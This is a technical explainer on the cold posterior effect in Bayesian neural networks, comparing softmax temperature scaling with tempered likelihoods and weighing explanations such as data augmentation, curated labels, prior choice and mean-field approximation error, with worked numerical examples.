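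The equivalence requires the noise variance to be fixed. If the model learns σ along with the weights, each data point multiplies the prior by a factor proportional to σ^(1 − 1/τ). At τ = 0.5 this factor is 1/σ, so with 100 data points, halving σ multiplies the prior by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Zhang notes that the altered prior then favours models with less noise, just as it favours confident classifiers.

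A classifier's softmax probabilities determine both which class is most likely and how random the labels are. It has no separate noise variance to adjust, so it can become more certain about the labels only by changing its logits. This is why the missing total depends on a classifier's weights but not on those of a regression network with fixed noise.

### Why T can be fitted and an unnormalised exponent can't

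Fitting T by minimising NLL works only because the softmax divides by the sum over classes. Without that division, the NLL of an example at exponent β = 1/T would be −β ln p_y. Since ln p_y is never positive, the lowest possible loss would be 0, and setting β to 0 would achieve it for any classifier. It would also turn every probability into 1, including those of wrong labels.

The division adds ln Z to the loss, and that term penalises small exponents. The table shows both terms for the two-class classifier that is always 95% confident and is right 80% of the time.

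| β | T | Unnormalised loss | ln Z | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.28 | −0.10 | 1.18 |

The unnormalised loss rises in a straight line from 0, while ln Z falls. Their sum has its minimum at T = 2.1, the value found earlier.

Bayesians face the same obstacle with τ. If they chose this exponent by maximising the tempered likelihood, a classifier's exponent would always go to 0 and the posterior would equal the prior. In regression, the exponent can also go to infinity, because a probability density can exceed 1 and so have a positive logarithm. Changing the units from metres to kilometres could therefore move the best exponent from 0 to infinity.

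There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to judge each τ by an untempered score on data that the posterior hasn't yet used, as SafeBayes does. The other is to restore the normalisation. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) maximises the normalised likelihood and uses the resulting exponent as 1/τ for the whole posterior, including the prior.

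### A softmax temperature during training

The division makes T learnable when the weights are frozen. If the weights can move too, T becomes almost redundant. The last layer of a classifier usually computes its logits as

z = Ah + b

where h is the vector of features from the layer before, A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. Dividing the logits by T gives

z/T = (A/T)h + b/T

A network with last-layer weights A and b and softmax temperature T makes the same predictions as a network with weights A/T and b/T and no temperature. Every network of either kind has an exact match of the other kind, so a fixed T doesn't change the set of functions the network can represent.

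The softmax temperature T changes the prior over functions. If the last-layer parameters A and b have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, then A/T and b/T have standard deviation s/T. Training with a softmax temperature of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1 is the same as training without a temperature and with a standard deviation of 10 in the last layer. In ordinary training, using a temperature T is equivalent to multiplying the last layer's weight decay by T². Without weight decay, the best achievable loss is the same at every T, although T still affects how quickly gradient descent moves.

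The match requires the last layer to have its own weights. It fails, for example, in language models that use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to produce logits, because rescaling the matrix also changes the inputs to the first layer. The match also requires predictions to use the same T as training. Suppose a network trained at T = 2 produces logits of 8, 4 and 0 where a network trained at T = 1 would have produced 4, 2 and 0. Setting T = 1 for prediction then raises the first network's confidence in the top class from 0.87 to 0.98. Temperature scaling also changes confidence this way, because it changes T after training, when the weights can no longer compensate.

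Wilson and Izmailov show visually how prior scale affects the logits. Networks drawn from a Gaussian prior with a variance of 10 strongly favoured a single class across all of CIFAR-10, because the huge logits saturated the softmax. With a suitably smaller variance, the networks spread their predictions over the classes. They also show that in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, prior variances in different layers can combine so that they affect only the scale of the output. In such a network, a softmax temperature can be equivalent to changing the prior scale in layers other than the last.

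This result also bears on the ResNet-18 test. A renormalised likelihood at temperature τ is equivalent to an ordinary likelihood with a last-layer prior that is 1/τ times as wide, as long as predictions use the same temperature. So if changing the prior scale can't reproduce the benefit of a low τ, the renormalised likelihood probably can't either. Kapoor and colleagues tried priors of various scales at τ = 1, and none reached the accuracy of the tempered posterior. Wenzel and colleagues found a cold posterior effect at every prior variance they tried on a 20-layer ResNet.

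The prior's scale matters less as the training set grows, but the missing total has a growing influence because it adds one factor of Z for each training input. For a classifier with its own last layer, this factor is the real difference between the two temperatures. Tempering such a classifier amounts to widening the last-layer prior, which people could do directly, and adding a preference for confident predictions on every training input.

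In a classifier with a linear last layer, doubling T along with the layer's weights A and bias b leaves every probability unchanged. The likelihood alone therefore can't determine T when it is fitted together with the weights, as Ng and colleagues do, and the estimate must depend partly on where the optimiser starts and when it stops. Regression with Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem, because no rescaling of the weights has the same effect as changing the noise variance. Ordinary temperature scaling avoids it by freezing the weights before fitting T.

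### The dispute over tempered observation models

Wenzel and colleagues regard a cold posterior as a sharp departure from Bayesian inference. Wilson and Izmailov reply that it is an ordinary posterior with a different likelihood. They define a new likelihood proportional to p(D | w)^(1/τ) and state that its ordinary posterior is "exactly" the tempered posterior of the original model. They illustrate this with a regression with Gaussian noise.

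Wenzel and colleagues call this argument wrong. A likelihood has to sum to 1 over the possible labels, so "proportional to" leaves out a division by Z, which varies with the weights. Dividing by Z adds the term Σᵢ ln Z(xᵢ, w) to the negative log posterior, so the result is no longer the tempered posterior. Wilson and Izmailov's section on the subject doesn't discuss this term.

Wenzel and colleagues are right that changing the likelihood is not enough for classifiers. Wilson and Izmailov's claim that it is enough holds exactly for their own example, regression with fixed noise. Zeno and colleagues show that a weaker version holds for classifiers, in which the prior has to change along with the likelihood. This counts as Bayesian only if a prior may depend on the training inputs.

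Zhang argues that it may. Applied to inputs X and labels Y, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, w) × p(w | X)

and the second factor is a prior that already depends on X. Most researchers replace it with p(w) because they don't know how to specify anything better for a deep network. On this view, tuning τ is a way of searching through a family of models for one that fits the problem better, and the name "fully Bayesian" is deserved.

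Such a prior is mathematically valid, but it still has to represent somebody's beliefs. With the usual p(w), an unlabelled photograph gives no information about the weights. With the altered prior and τ below 1, adding the photograph to the training inputs makes every network that classifies it confidently more plausible. That makes sense if someone chose the photographs because they were easy to label, but much less sense if they came straight from a street camera. The same τ controls both the likelihood and the prior, so an analyst can't adjust one without changing the other. Someone who picks the τ with the best validation score has found a useful model, but hasn't shown that the prior describes what they believed beforehand.

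Adding a class that takes the missing probability would also make the tempered likelihood valid when τ is below 1. Wenzel and colleagues call this construction "entirely non-Bayesian" because it assigns probability to an event that everyone knows is impossible. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, then at τ = 0.01 that class has a tempered probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the extra class gets the other 0.63.

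Kapoor and colleagues defend both the extra class and the interpretation of a label as 1/τ observations, but they add that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly.

The extra class is another way to describe the altered prior. Z is the probability that an input avoids the extra class, and the softmax at temperature τ gives the probability of each real label given that it does. Multiplying the prior by Z for every training input is therefore the same as updating the prior on the fact that none of those inputs fell in the extra class. If the extra class means that the labellers disagreed and the image was discarded, it describes a real event that the dataset can't contain. Wenzel and colleagues' objection is strongest when no such event exists.

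An input-dependent prior can also arise without tempering. Kapoor and colleagues' alternative lowers the prior count of every class. It keeps the ordinary softmax likelihood and multiplies p(w) by a factor for each training input. Like Z, that factor doesn't depend on the labels and favours confidence in any one class. They argue that such a prior is attractive because it favours confidence only on the training inputs. The network can still be uncertain about an unfamiliar photograph.

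Wilson and Izmailov's wider case for tempering doesn't depend on the claim about likelihoods. They argue that nobody fully believes a neural network model, so a posterior that allows for the model's faults reflects our beliefs more honestly than one that ignores them. They also reply to the complaint that a low τ counts the data more than once, saying that Bayesians already accept empirical Bayes, which uses the training data both to choose the prior and in the likelihood. Many Bayesians' acceptance of this double use doesn't show that counting each label 100 times is safe, and Wilson and Izmailov themselves note that empirical Bayes can lead to miscalibrated predictions.

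### Which likelihood makes the prediction?

Even if we accept the altered model, the usual way of predicting from a tempered posterior doesn't follow from it. A Bayesian who adopts a likelihood with softmax temperature τ should use that likelihood for new inputs as well, but in practice researchers draw weights from the tempered posterior and average the ordinary softmax probabilities at T = 1. Zhang also measures performance this way, so the argument that tempered posteriors are fully Bayesian applies to the posterior but not to the predictions Zhang evaluates.

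Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that the two models predict differently even when their posteriors are the same. In regression with fixed noise, the models predict the same mean but different variances. In the one-weight example at τ = 0.5, the posterior variance of the weight is 0.048, and both models predict a mean of 0.667 for a new input of x = 1. The predictive variance is 1.048 with the original noise variance of 1, and 0.548 with the altered model's noise variance of 0.5.

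For a classifier, the choice can change the predicted class. Suppose three settings of the weights, drawn from a tempered posterior with τ = 0.25, give a photograph these probabilities of showing a cat instead of a dog:

| Setting | Ordinary softmax | Softmax at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The ordinary average predicts a cat and the sharpened average predicts a dog. Sharpening never changes the class that a single network predicts, but it moves each network's probability by a different amount, and here it turns two mild predictions of "dog" into strong ones. Ng and colleagues compare both kinds of prediction in their experiments and treat the predicted class as identical by definition, which is correct for a single setting of the weights but not for an average.

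### The temperatures side by side

The table compares temperature scaling with a tempered likelihood and with a softmax temperature that stays fixed throughout training and prediction. The last column assumes a classifier with its own linear last layer.

| | Temperature scaling | Tempered likelihood | Softmax temperature fixed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The logits, divided by T | Each training label's probability, raised to 1/τ without renormalising | The logits, divided by T |
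| Data used | Held-out labelled data, to fit T | Training data, to form the posterior at a given τ | Training data |
| When | After training | During inference over the weights | During training and prediction |
| Effect on the predicted class | None for a single network | Can change it, because the average covers different weights | Can change it, but only through the prior or the path of training |
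| Effect on the weights | None | Changes how widely the posterior spreads and which weights it favours | Equivalent to changing the last layer's prior scale from s to s/T |
| Likelihood used to predict | Softmax at T | Usually the ordinary softmax, at T = 1 | Softmax at the same T |

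## Why do Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a likelihood temperature below one?

If the prior and likelihood are right, no other temperature should give better predictions on average than τ = 1. Wenzel and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers did much better at lower temperatures. One was a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other was a CNN-LSTM, a small text network trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Both had a Gaussian prior with variance 1 on every weight, and τ applied to the prior as well as the likelihood.

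Wenzel and colleagues drew weights by Langevin sampling with momentum, computing each gradient on a small batch of examples. They started each cycle with a large step size and reduced it almost to zero, because small steps follow the intended path more accurately. They saved one network at the end of each cycle. For the ResNet, 1,500 passes through the data produced 27 networks, whose predictions they averaged.

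At τ = 1, this average was worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Accuracy and NLL were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1, and the Brier score and ECE also improved. Even at τ = 0.0001, the average beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

### Was the sampling accurate?

A faulty sampler could produce the effect by itself. Small batches give noisy gradients, so the sampled weights may spread more widely than the true posterior. Lowering τ reduces the noise that the sampler adds on purpose, which could compensate for the extra spread.

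Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler's accuracy in several ways. Under exact sampling, the momentum of each weight follows a known distribution at each τ. The measured momenta matched this distribution, and a similar check on the weights also passed. The best τ stayed below 1 when they varied the batch size between 32 and 256. They also generated artificial data from the prior and model, so that τ = 1 had to be best on average, and the sampler did perform best there. Its results agreed closely with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more exact method, but these networks had at most three layers of ten units.

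In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of realistic size. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps using gradients from the whole training set, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for numerical error. On CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps. Collecting 720 samples on 512 specialised processors took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

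At τ = 1, the average of these networks had higher accuracy and lower NLL than either a single ordinary network or an ensemble of 50. For the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues also varied τ from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and NLL were best at τ = 1, though ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. These runs used only 40 networks per temperature, but a second result supports this finding. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings, the text network reached 85.5% accuracy at τ = 1, compared with 81% in the original paper. The effect on film reviews therefore seems to depend on the sampler's settings.

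HMC isn't perfect at this scale either. Separate runs agreed closely on 98% of the predicted probabilities for film reviews and 91% of those for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights differed a lot between runs. The differences in weights matter less here because we want to compare predictions.

### What changes when augmentation is switched off

The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 also differed from the original experiment by omitting data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues had randomly flipped images left to right and shifted them by up to four pixels. Izmailov and colleagues reran that experiment with the original sampler, with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

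| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, τ = 1 | Accuracy, τ = 0.1 | NLL, τ = 1 | NLL, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Yes | Per image | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | Per image | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 improved results with augmentation and worsened them without it, whichever normalisation the network used. The test compares only two temperatures, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit without augmentation at an intermediate value such as τ = 0.5. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. But the best result in the table combines augmentation with a low temperature. Switching off augmentation removes the effect but lowers accuracy by four points, so we still need to explain why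 a low τ works better with augmentation.

### How augmentation weakens the likelihood

Kapoor and colleagues give an explanation based on the sampler's average gradient. Let t₁(x), …, t_K(x) be the K altered versions of an image x. At each step, the sampler picks one version at random and computes the gradient of log p(y | tⱼ(x), w). Averaged over the random picks, the gradient for that image is

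(1/K) Σⱼ ∇ log p(y | tⱼ(x), w) = ∇ log Πⱼ p(y | tⱼ(x), w)^(1/K)

When the steps are small, only the average gradient affects where the sampler ends up, so it draws weights from

p_aug(w | D) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K)

This is a tempered posterior with τ = K for a dataset that contains every version of every image. Applying a further likelihood temperature of 1/K cancels the exponent and gives the ordinary posterior for the enlarged dataset.

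How much the exponent weakens the evidence depends on how much the network's predictions differ across the K versions. If the network gives the label the same probability on every version, the K factors multiply back to p(y | x, w), and augmentation changes nothing. If it can fit each version independently, the original image counts 1/K as much as it would without augmentation. For example, if K = 4 and a change in the weights raises the probability of the true class from 0.5 to 0.9 on the original image alone, the likelihood rises by a factor of 1.8 without augmentation, but only by 1.8^(1/4), or 1.16, with it.

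So the right τ is somewhere between 1/K and 1. Kapoor and colleagues warn against always using 1/K, because a person labelled the image only once. If every alteration left the image unchanged, τ = 1/K would count that one label K times.

They tested the prediction with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. AugMix, the most elaborate method they tried, blends many different distortions.

| Augmentation | Approximate K | Best τ for test NLL |
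|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix | Much larger | 0.0001 or lower |

More varied augmentation needed a lower temperature, as predicted. Augmentation also made the Bayesian average fit the original training images less well across a wide range of temperatures. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, however, accuracy peaked at τ = 0.001, lower than 100 versions alone could explain. Either accuracy is a poor guide to the right τ, or something besides augmentation also favours a low one.

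Kapoor and colleagues saw the same weakening with HMC on an artificial problem with two input variables. Adding reflected copies of the training points made the posterior fit the originals worse, and setting τ to 0.1 restored a nearly perfect fit. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the worse fit in such a small problem.

### How much is an altered copy worth?

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how much independent information the copies carry. Their simplest case is a measurement with variance σ² around an unknown mean. Augmentation makes B copies of the measurement by adding fresh noise with variance s² to each. The copies share the error in the original measurement, so they aren't independent. An analyst who treats them as independent can still recover the correct posterior exactly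 by setting

τ = (s² + Bσ²) / (s² + σ²)

With ten copies and both variances equal to 1, τ is 11/2 = 5.5. The ten copies therefore provide as much information as 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent copies.

This τ is above 1, while experiments with augmentation find the best τ below 1, because the two weight the copies differently. The analyst counted all ten copies at full weight, whereas the usual code averages over the copies and counts each image once. Averaging is the same as starting from τ = 10, so the remaining correction is 5.5/10 = 0.55. In general, the correction in the usual code lies between 1/B and 1, which agrees with Kapoor and colleagues.

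The example also shows that τ can be low even when augmentation adds no information. The average of the ten copies has variance 1.1, slightly worse than the original measurement's variance of 1. Here τ is 0.55 only because ten noisy copies together are more reliable than one. Augmented photographs, however, can add information, because a network can learn from them that a reflected cat is still a cat.

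If this account is right, a network already unaffected by an alteration shouldn't need a lower τ when that alteration is added to the training data. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, layers that make a network respond almost identically to reflected or rotated images. Adding rotations by multiples of 90° lowered the best τ considerably for an ordinary ResNet-20, but hardly at all for the version with group convolutions. They also built an almost invariant network, which did nearly as well at τ = 1 (under the usual convention) as at its best temperature when trained with only flips and those rotations. Adding random rotations of up to 10°, which did affect its output, made cooling helpful again.

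This is stronger evidence than the ranking of augmentation methods, because the experimenters changed the network's response to the same images. It also supports the explanation that the likelihood has a particular fault. Tempering only the likelihood gave the same best temperature as tempering the whole posterior.

### Can a valid likelihood remove the effect?

Augmentation also breaks the rule that a likelihood must sum to 1 over the labels. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog for one crop of a photograph, and 0.5 to each for another crop. The usual procedure averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to using 0.67 for cat and 0.22 for dog. These values sum to 0.89, and the sum varies with the network's weights, as it does for a tempered likelihood.

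In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built a valid alternative that averages either the probabilities, here 0.7 and 0.3, or the logits before the softmax. They could compute this likelihood exactly for a small fixed set of alterations. For an unlimited set, they used several random alterations per image to get a close lower bound. The cold posterior effect persisted in both cases.

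Nabarro and colleagues conclude that an invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation. They also reject the idea that augmentation simply enlarges the dataset. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, so counting each rotated version as a new example would give infinitely many examples and make the prior irrelevant. The versions' labels also aren't independent, since nobody labelled each version separately.

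Kapoor and colleagues accept the experimental result but argue that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly. For example, people don't label a photograph by averaging their opinions over all its possible crops. Bachmann and colleagues make the related objection that the model treats the altered images as hidden causes of the original, when they were made from it.

These replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim about augmentation. The strength of the likelihood needs correcting, and making the likelihood sum to 1 doesn't guarantee the right strength. Kapoor and colleagues also derived a likelihood that accounts for the dependence between augmented versions of the same example, but it was harder to sample from and brought no significant benefit over sharpening the ordinary one, so it is still unsettled which likelihood to use.

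### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison looks for the cause in how people assemble benchmark datasets. The earlier example, in which an image enters the dataset only if two people agree on its label, extends to any number of people S. If a network assigns probability p to the agreed class, the probability that all S people independently choose that class is pˢ. The single recorded label therefore counts as S labels in the likelihood, and the right temperature is 1/S.

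CIFAR-10 resembles this. Its creators told the labellers to leave out doubtful images, and one of the creators then checked every label. In a later project, about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They all chose the same label for almost half of the images, and at most two of them disagreed with the majority on more than three quarters.

The model doesn't match practice exactly, because practitioners ignore the rejected images and predict with the probabilities for a single labeller. In artificial data with known S, the best τ fell as S rose, but was only approximately 1/S.

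Aitchison then compared two selections of 12,500 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which volunteers classify images of galaxies. One selection was random, and the other contained the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most. Aitchison trained the network separately on 2,500 galaxies from each. Lowering τ cut the NLL and the error rate by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but only by about 20% on the random ones. Both runs used rotated images, so augmentation could explain the smaller effect, but it can't easily explain why the effect was so much larger on the high-agreement galaxies.

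A second test used the 50 labels per image from the later CIFAR-10 project. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image, but far less with all 50. Aitchison points out that this is close to what one would expect by construction, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much like τ = 1/50. The test therefore doesn't show that curation in particular is why cooling helps, because anything that left the one-label likelihood too weak would give the same result.

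In a third test, adding random errors to the training labels made the effect disappear and then reverse. Aitchison takes this as evidence against a faulty prior as the cause, because label noise shouldn't correct a prior. But a low τ makes the network fit every label closely, which hurts its predictions when many labels are wrong. Noise would therefore raise the best τ regardless of why it was low. The result shows that the best τ depends on label quality, but not that label quality caused the original effect.

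### Misjudged noise and the Dirichlet model

The same problem can arise in regression, where the noise has its own parameter. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith show that a cold posterior effect can appear in Gaussian process regression, even with exact inference, if the assumed noise variance is wrong. Tempering the likelihood multiplies this variance by τ, so if the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 0.1, setting τ = 0.1 gives the same posterior as the correct model.

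A softmax classifier has no such parameter, so Kapoor and colleagues use the alternative to tempering described earlier, which lowers the prior count α of every class. In this noisy Dirichlet model, each training image gives the posterior the factor

p_y × Πₖ pₖ^(α−1)

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k. At α = 1 the product is 1, and only the ordinary softmax likelihood remains. When α is small, the product is large for confident predictions, where most classes have probabilities near 0.

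For numerical stability, their experiments replaced this factor with a Gaussian approximation that treats each logit as a noisy measurement. With α = 10⁻⁶, the value they used on CIFAR-10, the target is about −0.3 for the logit of the labelled class and −20.7 for every other logit. The network is in effect regressing towards a gap of about 20 between the labelled class's logit and the others.

This model reached nearly its best accuracy at τ = 1, and its accuracy hardly changed with temperature, even with data augmentation. The ordinary softmax likelihood needed a τ far below 1 to do well. So tempering isn't the only way to account for clean labels in a Bayesian network.

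Two things weaken the result as an explanation, though. First, the experiment changed the form of the likelihood as well as the prior count. In a linear regression with Gaussian noise, a cold posterior has the same mean at every τ, so some of the insensitivity to temperature may come from the switch to regression. Second, α is itself adjustable. In tests with deliberate label errors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best α changed with the error rate, just as the best τ did. The Dirichlet model did clearly beat tempering on Tiny ImageNet when many labels were wrong.

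### Is the prior at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the effect. Networks drawn from their Gaussian prior assigned almost every CIFAR-10 image to the same few classes, which is implausible for real photographs. The effect also grew with network size in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, where adding or widening layers lowered the best τ. This may be because the prior contributes a factor for every weight, so a larger network has more prior factors for the same number of labels. But as an earlier section noted, no prior variance they tried removed the effect.

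Aitchison found that tempering had a strong effect even in an 18-layer ResNet trained to a single MAP estimate, with no averaging over posterior samples. In that setting τ only scales the weight decay, so the standard prior was shrinking the weights too much relative to the likelihood. The sampler therefore can't be the only cause, but the result doesn't show whether the prior is too strong or the likelihood too weak.

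Changing the shape of the prior can improve predictions, but it doesn't always reduce the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reports that a 2022 study by Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavy tails, which allow occasional large weights, can improve predictions and reduce the effect. However, Nabarro and colleagues report that a spatially correlated prior for convolutional networks, from the same 2022 study, improved a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but made the effect larger.

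Kapoor and colleagues add that the effect Fortuin and colleagues found on images of clothing without data augmentation was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. In the HMC runs on film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians, and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. These differences are too small to explain the gaps that Wenzel and colleagues saw.

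### A sign of underfitting

Zhang argues, in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, that the effect indicates underfitting. The argument rests on how the training loss changes with temperature. Let L(w) be the NLL on the training set. When only the likelihood is tempered, its average under the posterior changes with β = 1/τ at the rate

d(average of L)/dβ = −variance of L

A variance is never negative, so lowering τ never raises the average training loss. In the one-weight regression from earlier sections, the average loss exceeds the smallest possible loss by 0.90 at τ = 2, 0.47 at τ = 1 and 0.24 at τ = 0.5.

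If the loss on new data also falls when τ drops below 1, there is a distribution over weights that does better than the ordinary posterior on both training and new data. That is what underfitting means. (The formula concerns the average of the networks' separate losses. The loss of their averaged prediction can behave differently.)

This diagnosis rules out the explanation that the ordinary posterior fits the training data too closely. It doesn't identify a cause, since a prior that is too strong and a likelihood that is too weak both lead to underfitting. Zhang also argues that augmentation strengthens the effect when the altered images carry real information about how labels arise. Fitting the training set more closely then reduces the loss on new data more.

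### When the approximation is too uncertain

A low τ can help even if the prior and likelihood are correct, because the approximation to the posterior may be poor. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They study mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Statisticians usually expect this approximation to be too narrow, which would call for a τ above 1.

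Suppose a regression has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and noise with variance 1. All ten training inputs are (1, 1), so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. In the exact posterior, the weights have a strong negative correlation, which the mean-field approximation can't represent.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field | τ that would match them |
|---|---|---|---|
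| Each weight | 0.52 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Prediction at (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.18 | 11 |

The mean-field approximation gives each weight too little variance, but it gives predictions on inputs like the training data almost twice the correct variance. Cooling the posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by τ without changing the means, so τ = 0.52 corrects the variance of predictions at (1, 1). The error grows with the number of weights. With 100 weights and training inputs that are vectors of 100 ones, the same calculation gives τ = 0.011.

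Odgers and colleagues prove that, for a prior with equal variance in every direction, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. They also show that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, is always 1, so overestimates and underestimates balance. In the example, the two ratios are 1.91 and 0.09.

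Under this theory, a temperature above 1 is better for inputs unlike the training data, such as (1, −1). Izmailov and colleagues found the reverse with HMC, which doesn't have the mean-field error. When they added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits, individual networks sampled at τ = 1 fell to about 20% accuracy, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network, and lowering τ to 0.001 removed the difference. So we can't say in general which temperature works better when the inputs differ from the training data.

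### Seven methods and four priors

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin looked for the same dependence on the approximation in deep image classifiers, which are very different from linear regression. They left out data augmentation and lowered the temperature of the whole posterior from τ = 1 to τ = 10⁻⁷. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They repeated the experiment with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors wherever the method allowed it.

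Of the seven methods, two are mean-field methods and one is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the MAP estimate. The other four train several networks together and push their weights or predictions apart so that the networks don't all reach the same solution.

The choice of prior made little difference to accuracy or to the effect of temperature. The method mattered much more:

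- **Mean-field methods** showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and were the weakest overall even at their best temperatures.
- **The Laplace approximation** gave mixed results that depended on the measure. Its NLL was good and its ECE poor.
- **Networks pushed apart in their weights** performed about equally well at all temperatures.
- **Networks pushed apart in their predictions** showed a slight benefit from cooling.

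Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed in this experiment, so they compared the priors' shapes but not their strengths. They also chose learning rates by validation accuracy, which may not suit NLL or ECE. They used neither HMC nor Langevin sampling, so the results don't establish how well the exact posterior would predict. The results do show, however, that a cold posterior effect can be strong without any augmentation.

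### Which explanations can be true together?

The augmentation and clean-label explanations can both be true. Each implies that the ordinary likelihood is too weak, and their corrections multiply. If 100 versions of each image behaved independently and ten labellers had agreed on every label, the combined temperature would be 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.001. Nobody has measured either number directly for CIFAR-10, so many other combinations would fit just as well.

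But clean labels can't be the main cause of the original result. CIFAR-10's labels are equally clean with or without data augmentation, yet without it, lowering the temperature to 0.1 made both accuracy and NLL worse. That finding also counts against the Dirichlet argument that a softmax classifier doesn't trust its labels enough. In the HMC runs without augmentation, many individual networks were overconfident, and only their average was well calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues allow that the prior over weights can make a network more confident than their formula suggests, which apparently happened here.

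The claim that augmentation is largely responsible conflicts with the results of Cheng and colleagues only if it is applied to every inference method. The effect mostly disappears without augmentation when sampling is careful, but it remains with mean-field methods, where approximation error is the more likely cause. A practitioner who uses both augmentation and a mean-field method therefore has two separate reasons to expect the best τ to be below 1.

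The role of the prior is harder to determine, because strengthening the likelihood and weakening the prior have overlapping effects. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Noci and colleagues, who produced the effect without augmentation by training on a small part of a dataset, where the prior has more influence. Noci and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains every case, which fits the experiments better than any of the single explanations. But for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 that started the debate, the evidence for augmentation is by far the strongest.

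## How is each temperature chosen, and can both be used together?

An overconfident network usually needs a softmax temperature T above 1, which softens its predictions. Bayesian neural networks often predict best at a likelihood temperature τ below 1, which sharpens the posterior. The best values differ because the two temperatures correct different faults. Ordinary training can fit a single network so closely to its training data that it becomes overconfident, and a T above 1 reduces that confidence afterwards. A Bayesian average at τ = 1 may include many weight settings that fit the training data too loosely, and a lower τ concentrates the average on settings that fit better.

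Averaging also lowers confidence. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and two networks classify each photograph from different features. Each network always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of the photographs. Their average confidence there is still 80%, but they are right 94% of the time. Where they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. The average is therefore underconfident overall, and T = 0.5 corrects it exactly because it squares the odds, changing 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 where the networks agree and leaving even odds unchanged where they disagree.

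Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. Let Y be 1 for the positive class and 0 for the other, and let p be the predicted probability that Y is 1. They define

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first term is the Brier score, and the second is the Brier score we would expect if p were the true probability. DC is 0 for a calibrated classifier, and underconfidence makes it negative. For an equal average of M networks,

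DC(average) = (1/M) Σᵢ DC(pᵢ) − (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

The last sum is positive whenever two networks disagree, so an average of calibrated networks that disagree can't be calibrated. In the example, DC is 0 for each network and −0.058 for their average.

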